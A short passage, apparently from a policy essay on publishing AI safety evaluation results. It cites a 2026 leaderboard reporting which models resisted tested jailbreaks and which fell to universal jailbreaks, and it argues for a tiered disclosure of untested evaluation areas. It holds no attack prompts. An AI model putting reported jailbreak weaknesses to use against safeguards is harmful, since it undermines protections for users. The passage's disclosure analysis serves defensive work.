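*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) takes a similar approach to jailbreaks. Its public version reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every jailbreak tested, while many universal jailbreaks worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. It leaves out operational details that could help attackers. The researchers gave AI companies the full version before publication and offer it to governments, safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers. Naming models with known weaknesses gives attackers more information than an empty cell would,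 so this is a fairly strong precedent for publishing gaps in testing.

A developer could therefore publish every untested cell for everyday harms, and give an institute the full list for biological weapons. The clinic would lose little, because it needs to know whether the model gives safe answers in Arabic and doesn't need to know which weapons tests the developer skipped.
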